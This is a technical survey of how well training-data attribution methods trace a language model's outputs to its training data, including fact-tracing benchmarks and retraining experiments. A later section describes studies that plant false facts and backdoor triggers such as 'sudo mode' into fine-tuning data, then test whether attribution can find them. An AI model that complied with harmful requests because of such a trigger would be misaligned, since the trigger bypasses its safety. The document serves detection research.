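TracIn traced facts better with checkpoints saved before fine-tuning than with checkpoints from the run in which the model learned them. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that this is due to saturation, meaning that once the model predicts an answer well, the gradients for it are close to zero and contain little information about where the answer came from.

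They built a second benchmark, FTRACE-SYNTH, to remove both difficulties. Its facts link invented entities, so the model can't know any of them beforehand, and each entity has four names. "Entity-3300" might appear elsewhere as "MMMCCC-entity", which BM25 can't match. TracIn had a perfect MRR of 1.00, against 0.996 for RepSim and 0.877 for BM25. Of the top ten results, 99.5% were correct for TracIn and 52% for BM25. So gradients can identify the examples that taught a fact when the fact is entirely new to the model and shared words aren't enough to find them all. RepSim's MRR was almost as high, though, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer gradients to hidden activations.

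The small pool probably made the methods that use the model look better than they would with a larger one. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used a single pool of 10,000 examples for 100 FTRACE-TREX queries. TracIn's top result was correct for only 19% of the queries, compared with 83% for BM25. Chang and colleagues found an even larger effect with TRAK. Its MRR fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong sentences per query to 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences.

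### Reworded and disguised questions

If shared words explain BM25's success, rewording the questions should make it less accurate. When Chen, Kang and colleagues automatically paraphrased the FTRACE-TREX queries, BM25's share of correct top results fell from 83% to 62%, which is still far above TracIn's 19% on the original wording.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested harder disguises. They built FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 articles about things that don't exist, and continued training nine open models (roughly one to eight billion parameters) on the articles and variants of them. They asked the models questions that the articles answer. Given a model's response, and in some cases the question, a search method had to find the source article or a valid rewording of it. Each article also had an "anti-document", which kept the topic and much of the wording but left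 out or altered the facts needed for the answer. The table gives the average share of responses for which a valid source was in the top ten results.

| How the question was put | Best of eleven retrieval baselines | Ranker trained on labelled sources |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| With many words swapped, plus a key to the swaps | 39.1% | 44.4% |
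| Surrounded by unrelated text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly, or in several steps | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The baseline column shows the best of the eleven search methods for each model and type of question, so no single method would do this well throughout. For Qwen3-8B, one text-embedding method found 43% of sources for plain questions when it searched with both question and answer, but only 17% after the words had been swapped. When the search used only the answer, the share rose from 31% to 43%, presumably because the swapped words in the question had misled the search.

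These results show that retrieval by general similarity is fragile. They don't show that influence functions are less fragile, because the eleven baselines include neither a gradient method nor BM25. The only word-matching baseline, MinHash, is poor evidence about BM25 because it compares short runs of words and found almost nothing for the two largest models even with plain questions. Part of the decline may also occur because indirect questions lead the models to wrong answers, which no article supports.

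The trained ranker did better in every row, but it learned from thousands of responses labeled with their sources, which an investigator with an ordinary pretraining corpus would not have.

The labels record whether a document supports a fact, not whether it caused the model's answer. The anti-documents seem to have been part of the training text, so one with an altered fact could have pushed a model towards a wrong answer. The benchmark would still count that document as an incorrect result. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim.

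A similar concern applies to all fact tracing, because a method can do very well at it through reading comprehension alone. FASTTRACK, a method from Chen, Kang and colleagues, groups the training examples by topic and uses GPT-4 to judge which of them support the query. Its F1 score on FTRACE-TREX, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. FASTTRACK doesn't use the model that learned the fact, so it would return the same documents for a model that had learned nothing from them.

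### TrackStar and the tail-patch score

Chang and colleagues measured both whether a method finds passages that state a fact and whether the passages it finds affect the model. They pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, a filtered web corpus of 160 billion tokens. The queries were 5,415 facts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". These came from a larger set of facts, and the largest model could complete about a third of that set.

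TrackStar's score for a training passage $m$ and a query $q$ is the cosine of two processed gradients:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L_z}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(m,q) = \frac{G(m)\cdot G(q)}{\|G(m)\|\,\|G(q)\|}.$$

The gradient covers all parameters except those in the embedding layer, the layer that had worked best on FTRACE. $\sqrt{V}$ is the optimizer's running estimate of each parameter's typical gradient size, $P$ is the random matrix that compresses the result, and $R^{-1/2}$ is the curvature correction. The index for C4's 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

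The matrix $R = \lambda R_{\text{queries}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{training}}$ combines statistics from the gradients of the queries and the training passages. The query term reduces the weight of shared template wording, and Chang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that this affects roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. In a test on Wikipedia sentences, the mixture raised MRR from 0.295 to 0.365. However, it also makes a passage's score for one query depend on which other queries the investigator includes, even though the effect of removing the passage does not depend on them.

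They measured the effect on the model with the tail-patch score. Let $\theta$ be the finished model's parameters and $\theta_m$ the parameters after one tail-patch step on a retrieved passage $m$, with the pretraining settings unchanged. The score is the average change in the probability of the right answer over the top $k$ passages for each query, and then over all queries $Q$:

$$\text{tail-patch} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m\in \text{top}_k(q)}\big[p_{\theta_m}(q) - p_{\theta}(q)\big].$$

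The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model when each method searched all of C4, with $k = 10$. Gecko is a Google text-embedding model that, like BM25, uses no information from the model under study.

| Method | MRR | Hit rate in top ten | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
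| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 is twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the answer two and a half times as much as BM25's. C4 has no annotations, so another language model judged which passages state a fact. Manual checks found that model wrong in about one case in eight, which is too rarely to explain BM25's lead in finding them.

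TrackStar's curvature correction raises the tail-patch score only 8% above that of the gradient cosine, though both versions already include the optimizer's $\sqrt{V}$, itself a crude curvature correction. Scaling gradients to length one matters far more, because without it the search mostly returns long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. This is a little surprising, since the plain dot product is the usual first-order estimate of what one training step does. Using gradients therefore did not guarantee that TrackStar would win on this test.

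The order also reversed when the same model searched the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and rewriting the question templates didn't change that. Annotations on these sentences allowed a more direct comparison. Training for one step on a sentence known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for sentences chosen by TrackStar and 0.41 for those chosen by BM25.

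### Stating a fact and raising its probability

Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages that state a fact only partly overlap with the passages that most influence the model's answer. They call finding the first "attribution" and finding the second "influence". To see what kinds of passages TrackStar retrieved, they classified its top ten from C4 for each query. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, nearly 40% of the results stated the fact and another 40% mentioned at least part of one entity's name.

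Many of the remaining passages could plausibly support a guess. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answers Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage is about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. A model that has never learned the fact could guess the answer correctly from the first name. For the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage says that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results are noise, such as the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit, which is an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

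The two sets seem to move closer together as models improve. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training, and Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models depend more on text that states a fact. The evidence is fairly thin, because it comes from three models trained on one corpus. A higher MRR could also mean that gradients from better models are less noisy, which would make TrackStar a better search method regardless of what the model relied on. Even for the largest model, the annotated sentences had a much smaller effect than the text TrackStar retrieved.

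The tail-patch scores may also overstate the difference between documents that state a fact and documents that cause the model to predict it, partly because of how the two sets were selected. The annotated set contains on average 2.5 sentences per fact, which were not chosen for their effect on the model. TrackStar picks the best ten of 19.6 million candidates by a criterion closely related to the effect of a training step. With so many candidates, some will raise the probability of "Addis Ababa" more than a plain statement of the fact does, perhaps only because they repeat the name. The plain statement may still have been important to how the model learned the fact.

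The other reason is saturation. Chang and colleagues report scores separately for facts the model gets right and facts it gets wrong, using the correct answer as the target in both cases.

| Passages used for the extra step | Facts the model gets right | Facts it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated sentences that state the fact | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| TrackStar's top ten | 0.69 | 1.42 |
| BM25's top ten | 0.30 | 0.66 |

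TrackStar's passages are only 1.3 times as effective as sentences that state the fact when the model doesn't know it, but 2.2 times as effective when it does. This is likely because the model has already learned most of what a plain statement of a known fact could teach it, so repeating one has little effect. If so, passages that state a fact get their lowest tail-patch scores when the model has already learned the fact from them. These known facts are the ones fact tracing is supposed to explain.

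Passages that state a fact surely still differ somewhat from passages that cause the model's answer. TrackStar's passages still do better for facts the model gets wrong, and a model that guesses an answer from a person's first name didn't learn it from a statement of the fact. But these experiments can't show how large the difference is, because none of them removes anything from the training data.

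### What one extra training step can stand for

In the earlier example of two identical passages that teach an obscure fact, an extra training step has a much smaller effect than removal. Each copy moved the parameter $\phi$ halfway to 1, so it ended at 0.75. One more step on the same passage takes it to 0.875 and lowers the query loss by 0.023. Leaving out one copy would have raised the loss by 0.094, and leaving out both would have raised it by 0.469, twenty times the effect of the extra step. The better a model has learned a fact, the more the tail-patch score understates the effect of the passages that taught it.

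Tail-patching can also overstate a passage's influence. During pretraining, a passage shared each update with the rest of a batch of 1,024 sequences, but in a tail-patch step the update is based on that passage alone. A page that repeats "English" dozens of times may therefore noticeably raise the probability of "English" as an answer to any question about languages. Removing that page from C4 would probably change nothing, because thousands of other pages have the same effect.

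Despite these problems, the tail-patch score may still rank methods in roughly the right order. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, recommend it for models too large to retrain. They found that methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, in a nearly linear relationship. The exception was RepSim, which, like BM25 and Gecko, ranks text by similarity without using gradients. Agreement among gradient methods therefore doesn't show that the score compares them fairly with search methods. TrackStar also had the lowest LDS of the four methods that Quirke and colleagues tested on GPT-2, and its developers had not reported an LDS. So a method can have the highest tail-patch score and still predict retraining poorly.

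*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tests the tail-patch score more directly, by checking it against full retraining, and concludes that the score is a meaningful measure. In the paper's tests on writing style, Gecko was competitive with the paper's gradient method when only a few top passages counted, but fell behind as the number grew. The large advantage of gradients on C4 facts may therefore not extend to every kind of query.

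Tail-patch scores from different papers are often not comparable. Chang and colleagues take a separate step for each passage and average the changes in probability. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) puts all the top passages into one batch, takes a single step and records the change in log-probability. Using log-probability instead of probability can reverse a comparison. Raising an answer's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability and 0.69 to the log-probability. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds 10 percentage points to the probability and 0.18 to the log-probability. Averaging changes in log-probability therefore gives far more weight to facts the model barely knows.

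A tail-patch score is most useful to a developer who wants to know how more text of a certain kind would change a finished model. To find out what the model would lack without that text, the developer has to remove it, either by filtering out a topic before pretraining or by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) does with FTRACE-TREX.

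## Why fact-tracing results conflict: controlled benchmarks and removal

On FTRACE-TREX and C4, BM25 is better than any gradient method tested at finding documents that state a fact, but on a benchmark of planted false facts it finds fewer of the right examples than most of them. The benchmarks differ in corpus, questions and models, so the scores alone can't explain the reversal. Experiments that delete the retrieved documents and retrain the model help explain it, and so do datasets built so that researchers know where each fact came from.

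### Removing the statements of a fact

In 2023, Park and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.42 for TRAK, 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25 on FTRACE-TREX. They then tested whether deleting the retrieved examples would make a model get the facts wrong. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on the benchmark's examples and picked 50 facts that it got right only after fine-tuning. They made three reduced training sets, fine-tuned the pretrained model again on each, and averaged the results over eight models.

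| Examples removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All examples labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

With every labelled statement removed, the models still got 88% of the facts right. The labels therefore mark examples that would support the answer for a human reader, but the models could usually answer correctly without them. Park and colleagues suggest that some labels may be wrong, and that a model can combine facts from several examples. It might also pick up a pattern, so a sentence about Bulgarians could help it learn that a person from Korea is called Korean.

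A flaw in the experiment makes the labels look better than they are. Park and colleagues measured each fall in accuracy from 100%, because they tested only facts the original model got right. A model retrained on all the data with a new random seed would miss some of those facts anyway. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* repeated the test in 2026 with such models as controls, and they averaged 86%. Training noise could therefore account for most or all of the falls of 10% and 12%, though probably not for TRAK's 34%.

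### Planted false facts

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with tasks in data selection, toxicity filtering and fact tracing. Its fact-tracing task is designed to stop BM25 from winning through shared words. The researchers chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada. In half of the training examples whose correct answer was the first entity, they replaced it with the second. A model might then be fine-tuned on the claim that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. The queries are held-out questions that the fine-tuned model answers with the false entity, for example that the Italian businessman Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. A method should rank the altered examples for that pair near the top.

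Another test applied the same methods to a small version of FTRACE, with 285 facts and ten supporting examples for each. The table gives Recall@50 for Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. LESS adjusts gradients with optimizer statistics, compresses them and compares them by cosine similarity.

| Method | FTRACE | Planted false facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.858 | 0.236 |
| RepSim | 0.450 | 0.552 |
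| Gradient cosine | 0.129 | 0.584 |
| LESS | 0.165 | 0.573 |
| EK-FAC | 0.087 | 0.485 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks favoured word matching and that theirs allows a fairer comparison, but the task also changed. An FTRACE query asks about a fact that the correct examples state, so the query and the examples share names. In Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, no training example states where Ferrero died. The model learned to answer "Canada" to questions about Italy from examples about other people and things. BM25 therefore has little to match except "Canada" and some standard wording, and the training set also contains true statements about Canada. The two results don't really contradict each other, because BM25 does well when the query shares a rare name with its source and badly when the model has generalized from examples about something else.

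Jiao and colleagues then removed the top ten examples per entity, retrained the model, and counted how often it still gave the planted answer. They used only queries on which the model always gave that answer before removal, so the rate started at 100%.

| Method used to choose the ten | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| RepSim | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
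| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not run |

Lower values in the table are better, and gradient cosine does well throughout. The other results are hard to interpret. Each pair has roughly 60 altered examples on average, yet removing ten that BM25 chose eliminated about three quarters or more of the planted answers. The selection effect from Park and colleagues' test probably explains some of that drop, but there is no control retrained on the full data to measure it.

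Pythia-1B also gave the planted answer to only 9% of about 275 test questions, so its column covers at most about 25 queries, and BM25's 17.9% and LESS's 12.4% differ by only one or two. The largest model learned more of the false answers, so the gap between 1.0% for gradient cosine and 27.3% for BM25 is harder to dismiss. But LESS and gradient cosine both had MRRs above 0.96 for that model, and removing the examples they chose had very different effects. Even on this benchmark, how well a method finds the labelled examples is a poor predictor of the effect of removing its choices.

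The same mismatch is clearer on FTRACE. For Llama-3.1-8B, LESS had a Recall@50 of 0.036 and BM25 had 0.866. Jiao and colleagues then removed the ten examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model. It answered correctly 29% of the time without LESS's top ten and 39% of the time without BM25's.

### When harmless text looks like harmful text

To evaluate attribution methods on toxicity filtering, Jiao and colleagues placed fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned models on the mixture. The methods had to find the unsafe examples using a few held-out ones as queries. In a harder version, the training set also contained refusals, in which the assistant declines a user's harmful request.

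The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sources of unsafe data. The area is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one and about 0.01 for a random ranking. WildGuard and Llama Guard are language models trained to classify unsafe text, so they use no information about the model under study. The other rows give results for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Method | No refusals | With refusals |
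|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| RepSim | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Someone who only wants to clean a dataset would do better with a classifier. Adding refusals barely affected the classifiers but made the attribution methods perform much worse, because they flagged many refusals as unsafe.

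The choice of query mattered even more. LESS scored 1.000 for Pythia-1B on one of the three sources when the target was a held-out unsafe answer, but 0.002, no better than chance, when the target was the unsafe answer the model itself produced. Jiao and colleagues blame noisy gradients from the model's answers and use the held-out answers for the benchmark. Using held-out answers is reasonable for comparing methods, but an investigator usually starts with something the model produced.

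They also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained. For Llama-3.1-8B, removing LESS's choices lowered the rate of fully harmful answers on one source from 40.7% to 22.7%, below the 32.0% for a model trained with no unsafe examples. On another source, RepSim ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly, but removing its top 30 raised the rate from 60% to 74%. Differences in how well the methods detect unsafe examples can't explain either result. The rates are averages over five rounds of answers, which doesn't reduce training noise, so gaps of ten points between methods are weak evidence.

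In the data-selection tasks, the methods chose training text for a target skill. For a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, BM25 and gradient cosine both raised average accuracy on seven tests from 49.8% to 50.3%, though scoring and training with gradient cosine took eleven times as much compute. A classifier for educational text reached 50.6%. Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores to make the selections more diverse, and some methods did worse than random selection when there was too much or too little noise. For fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model, LESS scored slightly below the average of three random selections on all three target tests. The researchers conclude that no method is best across all tasks.

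Refusals may cause errors in gradient methods because gradients depend heavily on the form of an answer. To separate form from content, Kim, Jung and colleagues (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, 2026) rewrote five question sets in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data, and compared the gradients in eight models. After correcting for noise in individual gradients, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different question sets in the same format and about zero for the same questions in different types of format.

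Kim and colleagues also examined data that LESS had selected for three target tests. For MMLU, which uses lettered answers, examples with lettered answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the pool. But they acknowledge that examples in the right format often improve test scores. A gradient method that ranks such examples highly may therefore be correct about influence and still mislead someone looking for the source of a skill.

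### Invented functions and routing rules

The Controlled Attribution Benchmark, introduced in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varies the dataset's properties one at a time. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on invented facts, so the model can answer correctly only by learning from the fine-tuning documents or by guessing.

In the first task, each fact is an invented function that returns the same value for every input. The function and value names are new tokens the model had never seen. Another language model wrote the documents, each a little over a hundred words long, in seven styles, including tutorials and test files. The query asks for the function's output, using a wording and an input that appear in no document. Some versions add one distractor for each document, a single line that copies the query's wording and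 ends in the right value but names a different function.

The second task teaches rules for sending items to one of two queues. A suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whatever its other properties. The query describes a "valise" or a "holdall" with a new combination of properties, and neither word appears in any training document.

The main measure is Recall@N, where $N$ is the number of documents that teach each fact. A method scores 1 if those $N$ documents fill its top $N$ places. Chance is 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. These are the results for 50 functions without distractors:

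| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK with less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall collapsed largely because it compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers, its recall at 50 documents per fact was 0.51 instead of 0.07. Adding distractors reduced TRAK to about zero at every $N$ and EK-FAC to an average of 0.06. On the routing rules, EK-FAC averaged 0.19, the best of the gradient methods. BM25 stayed at 0.89 or higher in every setting, because a function's name or a rule's properties appear in both the query and the right documents.

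The number of times the model read each document also varies across the table. The developers fixed training at about 1,000 steps, so the model read each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were 50. This change may explain part of the decline in recall. The number of facts had less effect on most methods, but EK-FAC's recall with ten documents per fact fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100.

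Distractors also may not deserve a low score. Each one could teach the model to put a particular value after the query's wording, and so slightly raise the probability of the right answer. The model doesn't need them as a group, since accuracy reached 100% without them when each fact had five or more documents, and averaged between 78% and 99% with them. But nobody tested the effect of individual distractors by removing them and retraining.

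### How useful tokens get lost

The developers traced much of the poor recall to how a document's score combines its tokens' scores. A document's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, so its influence score is the average of its tokens' scores. Grosse and colleagues introduced these token scores to show which parts of a passage mattered. A token's score estimates the effect of leaving out the training signal for predicting that token. It does not estimate the effect of deleting the token from the text, because the model still uses the token as context when predicting later ones.

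In a document about an invented function, only a few of the roughly 250 tokens state the value the function returns. The rest are headings, code and ordinary prose, and their scores are mostly noise for this query, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes the useful scores.

The loss makes this worse. For one token it is $-\log p$, known as cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

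$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big) = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is smaller by a factor of $1-p$. If the model predicts a token with 99% probability, the factor is 0.01. After many passes through the documents, the model assigns very high probability to the returned values, so the tokens it learned the fact from produce almost no gradient. This is the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues suspected in their TracIn results.

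Suppose the two problems combine in a document of 200 tokens. Ten tokens state the answer, each with a log-odds score of 1 and a probability of 0.99. The other 190 have random log-odds scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5. With log-odds gradients, the answer tokens contribute 10 to the total and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the document stands out. With cross-entropy, the answer tokens contribute only 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens wouldn't help, because the answer tokens score only 0.01 each and nearly all of the top ten would be noise.

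### The two fixes

The first fix is to use log-odds gradients for the training documents without changing the curvature estimate. The second is to score each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. Recall below is averaged over the number of documents per fact.

| Method | Version | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Standard | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
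| | Top ten tokens only | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| | Log-odds only | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| | Both | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | Standard | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| | Top ten tokens only | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| | Log-odds only | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| BM25 | Standard | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Without distractors, changing the loss was enough to find almost every document about a function. With distractors, the second fix, summing the log-odds token scores instead of averaging them, matters mainly because of document length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 250, so averaging favours the distractor. Summing raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the gradient dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Summing is also more faithful to training when the loss is averaged over all the tokens in a batch, as is common for language models, because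 longer documents then have more effect.

With both fixes, TrackStar recovered to 0.96 when there were no distractors, but it reached only 0.13 when distractors were included. The developers suspect that the way it scales gradients again favours short documents.

### The fixes tested by retraining

Better recall on invented facts would matter little unless the new rankings also predicted the effect of removal, so the developers repeated Park and colleagues' experiment on FTRACE-TREX with some improvements. For every method, they removed 11,522 examples, the number the labels mark for the 50 chosen facts. They measured each fall in accuracy against controls with matching seeds, using eight seeds for the gradient methods and three for BM25 and the labels.

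| Examples chosen by | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall on other facts of the same kind (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% | 12 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 27% | 15 |
| EK-FAC, both fixes | 46 | 28% | 14 |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 7 | 8% | 3 |
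| Gradient dot product, both fixes | 23 | 18% | 8 |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% | 2 |
| Labels | 9 | 100% | 1 |

For TRAK, the fix is to drop a factor of $1-p$ from its formula, which already uses log-odds gradients. The published version's 8 points compare with 34% in Park and colleagues' test, but that test averaged TRAK's scores over ten models, removed about 50% more examples, and counted training noise as part of the fall.

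Removing the text that BM25 selected took out 76% of the labelled examples and lowered accuracy by 15 points, with a standard error of 5. The published versions of TRAK and the gradient dot product did not lower it any more than BM25 did. EK-FAC lowered it twice as much before any fix, although it found only 17% of the labelled examples. So influence functions were already better than word matching at finding text the model depended on, but the usual fact-tracing measure did not show this.

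Part of the fall in accuracy isn't specific to the 50 facts. Both fixed versions of EK-FAC also lowered accuracy by about 15 points on other facts with the same relation, such as other birthplaces (last column). The developers attribute this to some of the top-ranked examples teaching the general pattern of answers to such questions. This supports Park and colleagues' suggestion that models learn partly from examples of the same form. Accuracy on unrelated facts changed by at most four points.

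### How much the loss and the averaging explain

On FTRACE-TREX, changing the loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and top-ten scoring adds about two points for EK-FAC. The original loss probably hurt TRAK's removal results badly and EK-FAC's moderately. Neither change explains why BM25 is so much better at finding labelled statements, since EK-FAC with both fixes still removed only 28% of them. That gap exists mostly because the labelled text differs from the text that influences the model's behaviour.

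The loss is unlikely to explain low LDS values either. When Park and colleagues dropped the factor of $1-p$ from TRAK in a test on image classifiers, its LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.391. The factor is part of the training loss's gradient, so a score without it is no longer an influence function. The log-odds score omits the factor and so credits an example for content the model has already learned. This seems to work better when a removal takes out much of the evidence for a fact. The more accurate version may therefore depend on the kind of removal, and no one has compared the two versions' LDS on a language model.

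Much of the failure on the routing rules remains even with both fixes, with EK-FAC averaging 0.55 and BM25 averaging 1.00. EK-FAC's settings may be partly responsible. The developers used almost no damping on the invented facts, but for FTRACE-TREX they tuned the damping on 200 other facts. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between tasks, and an investigator without labels would have no obvious way to choose it.

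The models in the benchmark are unusual too. Fine-tuning on 50 functions or rules lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. All answers are single tokens, and the gradients are computed only for a LoRA adapter.

A bigger gap is that the developers retrained models without the top-ranked documents only on FTRACE-TREX. On the invented facts, they still score methods by recall of labelled documents, the measure that the removal tests cast doubt on. The labels are much more reliable there, since the model can't have learned a new token's meaning from anywhere else. But, as with duplicated passages, the documents about a function are necessary only as a group, and perfect recall doesn't show how many would have to be removed before the model forgot the function.

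## Labelled fine-tuning sets: where representation similarity beats influence functions

RepSim did better on average than the gradient methods on Jiao and colleagues' toxicity task, which uses labelled examples mixed into fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues used the same kind of setup in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, released in 2024 and published in 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They concluded fairly firmly that influence functions do not work on these models.

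### Harmful answers, matching classes and backdoors

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two chat models with about seven billion parameters each, using LoRA. They compared four methods:

- The gradient dot product.
- LiSSA, which approximates the effect of the inverse Hessian by repeated updates, in this case ten.
- DataInf, which inverts each training example's curvature separately and averages the inverses. This replaces a slow matrix inversion with a simple formula.
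- RepSim, using the activations of the last token in the final layer.

The first task was to find harmful data in a training set that mixed 20 harmful requests with compliant answers and up to 230 harmless instructions. The queries were harmful answers, and the 20 harmful examples counted as correct results.

The second task was to find training examples of the same class as the query. One dataset had sentences that each expressed one of five emotions. Another, Grammars, had ten ways of transforming a sentence, such as reversing the word order or removing the vowels. The third, MathQA, had ten types of arithmetic word problem.

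In the third task, a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" at the end of a harmful request made the model comply. Only training examples with the same trigger as the query counted as correct.

The table shows how often the top-ranked example was correct for Llama-2. The chance levels for the backdoor task assume that prompts without a trigger form one more category of the same size.

| Task | Chance | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
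|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 25% | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 8% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion | 20% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammars | 10% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| MathQA | 10% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 50% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
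| Backdoor, five triggers | 17% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

RepSim also led on every task for Mistral. But a method can get the top result right and still miss most of the harmful data. Li and colleagues also measured coverage, which for this task is the share of the 20 harmful examples that appear in the top 20. With 8% harmful data, RepSim's coverage was 51% for Llama-2 and only 16% for Mistral, compared with 10% to 14% for the other methods. Deleting RepSim's top 20 for a Mistral query would therefore remove only about three of the 20 harmful examples.

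An accuracy of 0.1% is also far below the 8% a random ranking would achieve. Noisy scores alone would not produce such a low accuracy, so something must have pushed harmless examples to the top of the ranking.

### The three explanations

Li and colleagues' first explanation is error in the inverse Hessian. They argue that if the Hessian $H$ has a rank much smaller than its size, then with damping $\lambda$

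$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I, \qquad \text{with an error of about } \frac{\|H\|}{\lambda^2}.$$

They illustrate this with simulated random matrices. If it held for real models, influence functions would rank examples by gradient dot product, as they do with very heavy damping. That would explain why LiSSA and the gradient dot product gave nearly identical results.

However, the derivation expands the inverse as a series that converges only if the curvature is smaller than the damping, which low rank doesn't guarantee. With damping 1, the true multiplier along a direction with curvature 100 is 1/101, but the approximation gives 1. A low-rank Hessian has few such directions, but the training gradients tend to lie in them.

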